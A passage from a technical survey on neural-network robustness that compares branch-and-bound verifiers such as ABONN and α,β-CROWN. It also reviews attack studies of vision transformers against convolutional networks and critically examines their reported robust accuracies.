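Splitting raised the total from 22 to 242 of the 300 images. Neither the attack nor the verifier resolved the other 58. Almost all of the improvement came from splitting ReLUs, and splitting the attention operations as well added only seven images. This is plausible because a split removes a ReLU's error completely, while halving the range of one factor in a product only halves the product's largest error. Splitting other operations matters more in networks without ReLUs. On one network that uses sine functions instead, it raised the number of certified images from 4 to 60 out of 100.

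Splitting doesn't always make up for loose softmax bounds. On 24 artificial attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 12 with Vertex-Softmax in about 0.04 seconds each. A branch-and-bound verifier with a ten-minute limit certified 7 and took 395 seconds on average.

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2023 and 2024. The competition runs all tools on hardware of equal cost, and participants must fix their settings before seeing the final test problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

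### Steering the tree with Monte Carlo rules

The order in which branch and bound visits subproblems matters if the ball contains an adversarial example, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, choose the order with a rule from Monte Carlo tree search. Their tool, ABONN, gives each unsettled subproblem the score

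λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(p/p_min),

where K is the number of ReLUs, p is the subproblem's negative bound and p_min is the lowest such bound. A very negative p suggests that the subproblem may contain an adversarial example. Depth counts because the bounds become more accurate with every split, so a negative bound deep in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm. A parent takes the higher score of its two children. ABONN then adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited and follows the child with the highest total.

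In a small example, the two halves of the original problem have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN explores the second half first and finds a real violation there, so it does not need to evaluate two subproblems in the other half.

Unlike DeepGame, ABONN needs no random play-outs, because it uses the bound to estimate how promising a subproblem is. If it settles every subproblem without finding an adversarial example, it also proves that the ball is safe.

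Fukuda and colleagues compared ABONN with α,β-CROWN and with a basic branch-and-bound search that goes through the tree level by level. Each had up to 1,000 seconds per problem:

| Network | Problems | Level by level | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
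| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

The new order helped greatly on the three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks but not on the fully connected MNIST ones. As expected, it mainly saved time on problems with an adversarial example. It also sped up some proofs of safety on the deep CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to better choices of which ReLU to split. All five networks use only ReLUs, so these results don't show how well the rule would work with attention.

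### Compared with searching over pixels

The two approaches need different information and run into different limits:

| | DeepGame | Verifiers that use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a lower bound | The network's outputs and a valid Lipschitz constant | All weights, and constraints or linear bounds for every type of layer |
| What the search or proof covers | Images on the grid | Every image in the ball |
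| What limits it most | Number of input dimensions | Number of nonlinear operations and size of the ball |

A certificate for an L∞ ball of radius ε also covers the L₂ ball of the same radius, since no single dimension can change by more than the total L₂ distance. The MNIST certificates at ε = 0.02 therefore prove a safe L₂ radius of at least 0.02 for all points, not only those on a grid. They also cover changes of up to 0.02 to all 784 pixels at once, an L₂ distance of up to 0.56. DeepGame's lower bound of 0.012 for the handwritten 4 applies only to grid points. The two bounds come from different networks, so they don't measure how much better one method is.

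Binary search can also bring the bounds to within 0.001 of each other if every search finishes, whereas Wu and colleagues reported bounds of 0.012 and 2.84. The gap can remain wide if the verifier keeps running out of time. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while most verifiers use rounded numbers. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked for this in one Fashion-MNIST test and found no certificates close enough to the limit for rounding to matter.

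Searching over pixels still has an advantage for upper bounds because it works with any network that returns a prediction. It can run on Zhang's self-attention network, whose first attention layer has 576 positions, while the real-image networks in the Vertex-Softmax tests had at most 49. In artificial tests at ε = 0.02, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 positions to zero with 32 or more. However, more positions don't always make certification harder, since the 49-patch MNIST network was easier to certify than the 16-patch one.

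Certified percentages can also mislead when comparing architectures, because an attention network may have a lower percentage than a convolutional one simply because its bounds are looser. Attacking one network and certifying the other can give a valid comparison. If, at the same ε, an attack fools network A on 40% of the test images and a verifier certifies network B on 70%, then B can fail on at most 30%, so it is more robust than A at that radius. Shi and colleagues' vision-transformer results and the Vertex-Softmax experiments compare verifiers on the same networks, so they can't settle whether attention makes a classifier less robust than convolution. Liao and colleagues do compare architectures, and their exact radii avoid the problem of loose bounds, but they compare attention only with MLPs.

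## What attacks show about vision transformers and convolutional networks

Most comparisons of vision transformers and convolutional networks rely on attacks, because attacks can run on networks of almost any size. Like Monte Carlo tree search, attacks give only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, so these studies can show that a network is fragile but not that it is robust.

### Robust accuracy and the distribution of safe radii

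These studies rarely report a radius for each image. Instead, they fix a radius ε and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within ε. The exact value would be

R(ε) = share of test images with MSR > ε,

counting the MSR of a misclassified image as 0. R(0) is the ordinary accuracy. R can only fall as ε grows, and the area under the whole curve is the average MSR of the test set.

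Comparing two networks at one point on the curve can be misleading, because their ranking can reverse at a different ε. Suppose network A has an MSR of 0.02 on each of four images, and network B has 0.005 on two of them and 0.05 on the other two. At ε = 0.01, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At ε = 0.03, A has 0% and B still has 50%.

An attack can only overestimate R(ε), because every image it fails on counts as safe. A network can therefore appear more robust than another just because the attack works less well on it.

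### The comparisons of 2021

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, compared publicly available ImageNet networks under L∞ attacks on 1,000 test images. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and returns the image to the ball whenever it leaves. The other was AutoAttack. These are some of their results, in per cent:

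| Network | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B, trained with SAM | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-B behind a ResNet | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 0.9 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
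| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 0.5 |

The last three are convolutional, and ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers. Swin is a transformer whose attention covers only small windows of the image. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but has no attention.

The plain vision transformers did better than the convolutional networks under both attacks, but only at very small radii. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level. At 0.01, or about two and a half levels, none of these networks kept more than 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

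The models' ranking also depends on the attack. ConvNeXt-S does not beat the SAM-trained ViT-B variant under either attack, but it comes close to ViT-B under PGD and falls far behind under AutoAttack. Swin-S drops from 40.0% under PGD to 7.9% under AutoAttack, below even VGG16. Shao and colleagues write that no convolutional network exceeds 30% under PGD at this radius, but their own table gives ConvNeXt-S 42.4%.

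Attention alone doesn't explain these results, since MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, beats every convolutional network in the table under AutoAttack, and the attention-based Swin-S loses to all of them. Training also matters a great deal. A ViT-B trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights that can change slightly without raising the error much, is 20 points more robust than the standard ViT-B, even though it had no pretraining on a larger dataset. By comparison, the standard ViT-B is 27 points ahead of ResNet50-32x4d.

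Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to their weaker reliance on high-frequency patterns, such as fine edges and noise, which alternate within a few pixels. To test this, they split each PGD perturbation into frequencies and applied only the low or only the high ones. At ε = 0.01, ViT-B kept 55.8% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d kept 59.0% under the low frequencies alone. Under the high frequencies alone, their accuracies were 33.4% and 3.3%. Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B lowered its high-frequency result to 7.3%, so the convolutional layers seem to introduce this sensitivity.

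The filter removes part of a perturbation that PGD optimized as a whole, so the test doesn't measure the worst possible high-frequency perturbation. The full perturbation left ViT-B with 0.9% accuracy. The low-pass filter keeps 32 × 32 frequency components, while the high-pass filter keeps 192 × 192, or 36 times as many. The test is still informative for comparing two networks under the same filter, but less so for comparing the two filters on one network.

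Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, got a different result at much larger radii. They allowed L∞ changes of 0.062 on ImageNet, about 16 brightness levels, and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Both CW and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced every vision transformer and convolutional network tested to 0% accuracy. This is consistent with the results of Shao and colleagues, whose accuracy curves had already reached almost zero at 0.01.

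The single-step FGSM attack would have produced a clear but meaningless ranking. On ImageNet, the largest Big Transfer network, a ResNet variant pretrained on a large dataset, kept 60.9% accuracy under this attack. The transformers kept between 23.1% and 29.8%, and the ordinary ResNets kept at most 18.1%.

Mahmood and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image designed to fool one network fools another as well. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly and reported the most transferable of three attacks. The following percentages are for ImageNet:

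| Attacked network | Fooled ViT-L | Fooled Big Transfer R50 | Fooled ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| Big Transfer R50 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 |

Adversarial examples transferred well between the two vision transformers and between the two ordinary ResNets, but much less from one family to the other. Attention is not the only possible cause of this gap, because examples from the Big Transfer network also rarely fooled ResNet-50, even though both are convolutional.

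Weak transfer suggests that the networks' nearest adversarial examples lie in different directions, but it doesn't show which network has the larger radius. Attacking one network and testing the resulting images on the other is therefore a poor way to compare them.

Attacks transfer poorly between vision transformers and convolutional networks, and Mahmood and colleagues tried to use this as a defence by choosing at random, for each query, between a vision transformer and a Big Transfer network. This raised robust accuracy by 32 to 73 points under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Some of this gain may come from the random choice, which makes the labels inconsistent from query to query. An attacker who knew both networks could combine their gradients, which succeeded on 74.0% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

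Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) covered more norms in the third study of that year, *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They conclude that transformers, with or without convolutional parts, are more robust than convolutional networks, but their detailed results are mixed. Under PGD with L∞ changes of 1/255, the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L and better than ViT-B. Under CW with the L₂ norm, ViT-L did better than the other networks, which were about equal. Under PGD with the L₂ norm, hybrids of transformers and local processing did best, and the plain transformers beat ResNet.

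The plain transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a dataset of about 14 million images, while the other networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. Most of the gradient attacks also ran for only ten steps, so a low success rate may mean the attack stopped too early.

### What remains when the training matches

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such studies compared networks that differed in size and training. They compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and the two reached almost the same ordinary accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At ε = 4/255, both fell to 0%.

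The transformer therefore led by 4.3 points, whereas ViT-S led ResNet50-32x4d by 34.9 points in the tests by Shao and colleagues. Much of this difference probably comes from training. A publicly released DeiT-S, which had also learned from another network's predictions, reached 43.1% in those tests, about twice the figure for the DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained.

They then used adversarial training, which attacks the training images as the network learns from them. The networks trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and faced the same radius in the test:

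| Network | Activation function | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. ResNet-50 was 9 points behind the transformer with ReLU, but switching only this function to GELU left a difference of 0.01 points. That is five of the 50,000 validation images, probably far less than the variation between two training runs of the same network.

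However, the two training recipes differed. DeiT-S kept its own optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, and its stronger data augmentation, which alters training images at random. With ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S's robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. ResNet-50 failed to train with the transformer's optimiser. DeiT-S also failed at first, reaching only about 4% until Bai and colleagues phased in the augmentation over the first ten epochs. A recipe that suits one architecture can badly handicap the other, so there may be no neutral recipe for comparing them.

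For this reason, Shao and colleagues defend comparing networks that were each tuned by their own developers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, do the same, objecting that cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its augmentation makes it perform much worse than it could. Comparing separately tuned networks is right for someone choosing which one to use, but it can't show that attention caused a difference in robustness. Training the networks similarly isolates the effect of architecture better, though possibly in a setting that nobody would use.

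Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner between transformers and recent convolutional networks. They measured performance on unfamiliar kinds of images and the reliability of the networks' confidences, not resistance to attacks, so their results aren't direct evidence about safe radii. But one of their experiments weakens a popular argument for attention, that a network able to relate all parts of an image will base its decision on more of them.

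In one experiment, 13 networks were trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Either half was enough to determine the class. Every network remained at least 95% accurate when the photograph was replaced with a random one, but accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing, when the digit was replaced. Both the transformers and the convolutional networks had learned to rely on the digit.

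Bai and colleagues found that transformers outperformed convolutional networks on unfamiliar kinds of images, and credited the transformer architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks can outperform transformers on such images after adopting some of the transformers' design elements. Either result could hold even if the two kinds of network did not differ in the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

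### Attacks on a few pixels or one patch

DeepGame's search with a grid step of 1 makes a few extreme changes, so the closest comparison is with attacks that change only a few pixels. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a random search over few-pixel and patch changes that needs only the network's outputs. It reports higher success rates for few-pixel changes than leading gradient-based attacks.

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the few-pixel attack JSMA on 100 images, and it fooled every network on all of them. They call the plain transformers more robust, partly because the perturbations covered a wider range of frequencies. But JSMA changed fewer than 1% of the pixels on these transformers and more on the convolutional networks, so the L₀ upper bounds on the safe radius are larger for the convolutional networks.

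Patch attacks limit changes to small regions instead. Bai and colleagues pasted four patches, each with an optimised texture, over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with augmentation that included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when it was also trained with CutMix, and 52.4% when random distortions were added. The apparent advantage of attention came from this difference in training augmentation.

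A stronger attack reversed the ranking of the publicly released networks. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allows unlimited changes within one 16 × 16 patch, or 1/196 of the image, and uses gradients to choose the pixel values. On transformers, the attack picks the patch that receives the most attention and aims to increase that attention further. On convolutional networks, it picks the patch where the gradients are largest. On 2,500 ImageNet images, changing one patch reduced accuracy to 6.25% for the transformer DeiT-S and 24.00% for the convolutional ResNet-50. Changing two patches reduced it to 0.20% and 6.65%.

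Fu and colleagues then varied how concentrated the changes were. In the following test, the attack could change 0.5% of the pixels, about as many as one patch contains, but could spread them over more patches. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Patches the attack could use | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
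| All 196 | 3.57 | 0.16 |

ResNet-50 is more robust when an attack's changes are all in one patch, and DeiT-S is more robust when they can be anywhere. But when the attack could change only 0.05% of the pixels, or about 25, DeiT-S was more robust however many patches the attack could use.

The table also shows that the attack is not optimal. An attack that can use all 196 patches could choose the same pixels as one limited to 16, so exact robust accuracy can't be higher with all the patches available. But the measured accuracy of DeiT-S rises from 1.44% to 3.57%, so its true robust accuracy with all patches is at most 1.44%. At 0.05%, the measured accuracy of ResNet-50 rises from 38.54% with 32 patches to 49.20% with all of them, so the 49.20% figure is at least ten points too high.

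Limiting the size of the changes has a similar effect to spreading them out. With one patch and different L∞ limits, the robust accuracies in per cent were:

| Largest change to a pixel value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 | 35.18 |
| 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.00 |

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), the most recent direct comparison of the two architectures, shows how much the result depends on the attack. Its attack, like DeepGame's tree search, needs only the network's predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and restores groups of pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified. A small learning program sets the size and order of the groups.

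They compared it with SparseEvo, an earlier attack that evolves a population of pixel masks, and with two attacks that use gradients, PGD₀ and σ-zero. Each attack ran on 200 ImageNet images, and the first two could query the network up to 5,000 times per image. The figures show the percentage of images that each attack pushed into any wrong class:

| Attack | ResNet-50, 0.1% changed | ViT, 0.1% changed | ResNet-50, 0.5% changed | ViT, 0.5% changed |
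|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo | 21.5 | 30.0 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| RLGPA | 89.0 | 63.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| PGD₀ | 74.0 | 46.5 | 100 | 91.5 |
| σ-zero | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The strongest attack, σ-zero, fooled both networks on every image by changing at most 0.1% of the input, so the true robust accuracy of both at these limits is 0% on these images. SparseEvo makes the transformer look more fragile, while RLGPA and PGD₀ make ResNet-50 look more fragile. The differences in these other rows arise because those attacks failed to find changes that would have fooled the networks.

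### Why attention could help or hurt

Self-attention can pass a change in one patch to every position in a single layer, while convolution spreads it gradually from layer to layer. But if an image is split into 196 patches with equal attention scores, each gets only about 0.5% of the weight, so the others dilute a change to any one of them.

An attacker can undo this dilution by raising the altered patch's score. Raising it by 3 increases the patch's weight from 0.5% to 9%, and raising it by 6 increases it to 67%. Every position that gives the patch such a high score then takes most of its information from that patch. A large change to a whole patch can move the scores this far, but small or scattered changes may be too weak. This would explain why the ranking of DeiT-S and ResNet-50 depends on how strong and concentrated the changes are.

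Fu and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. In one example they show, an ordinary PGD attack barely changed the attention weights of DeiT-S, while Patch-Fool changed them substantially. The choice of patch also mattered less for DeiT-S than for ResNet-50. DeiT-S had 7.41% accuracy when a random patch was attacked and 6.25% when the most attended patch was attacked. ResNet-50 had 31.57% with a random patch and 24.00% with the best choice. However, most of the damage to DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, occurred without rewarding the attack for drawing attention to the patch. Adding that reward lowered accuracy only from 22.12% to 18.95%.

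Each position in the first attention layer of Zhang's network is a single pixel, so one extreme pixel change can alter a position's input as drastically as a whole-patch attack does in DeiT. This could be one reason why Zhang's network has smaller upper bounds, if the difference is not due to chance.

### Model size and adversarial training

Whether a transformer or a convolutional network is more accurate under the one-patch attack can depend on the sizes compared. DeiT-B kept an accuracy of 18.95%, less than the 22.64% of ResNet-152 but more than the 12.66% of ResNet-18. Larger networks are not always more robust, though. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured accuracies of 48.1% for ViT-S (49 million parameters), 39.8% for ViT-B (87 million) and 46.6% for ViT-L (304 million).

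The L∞ comparisons of networks without adversarial training mostly involve changes smaller than one brightness level. Adversarial training makes comparisons at larger radii possible, but ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which tied, are only one pair of fairly small networks from 2021. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite an early finding that adversarial training did not make vision transformers more robust than large convolutional networks such as WideResNet-34-10. They suggest the transformers might have needed more data or longer training.

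Neither result shows which architecture is more robust among the larger networks trained since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under a given attack, but it can't isolate the effect of attention because its entries also differ in size, data and training.

A fairer comparison would run several strong attacks on both networks and keep the smallest adversarial distance for each image, as in a repeat of Zhang's experiment. The result would still apply only to the chosen norm and to networks of that size and training. In the studies above, changing just the norm, the network size, the training or the attack was enough to remove or reverse a lead.
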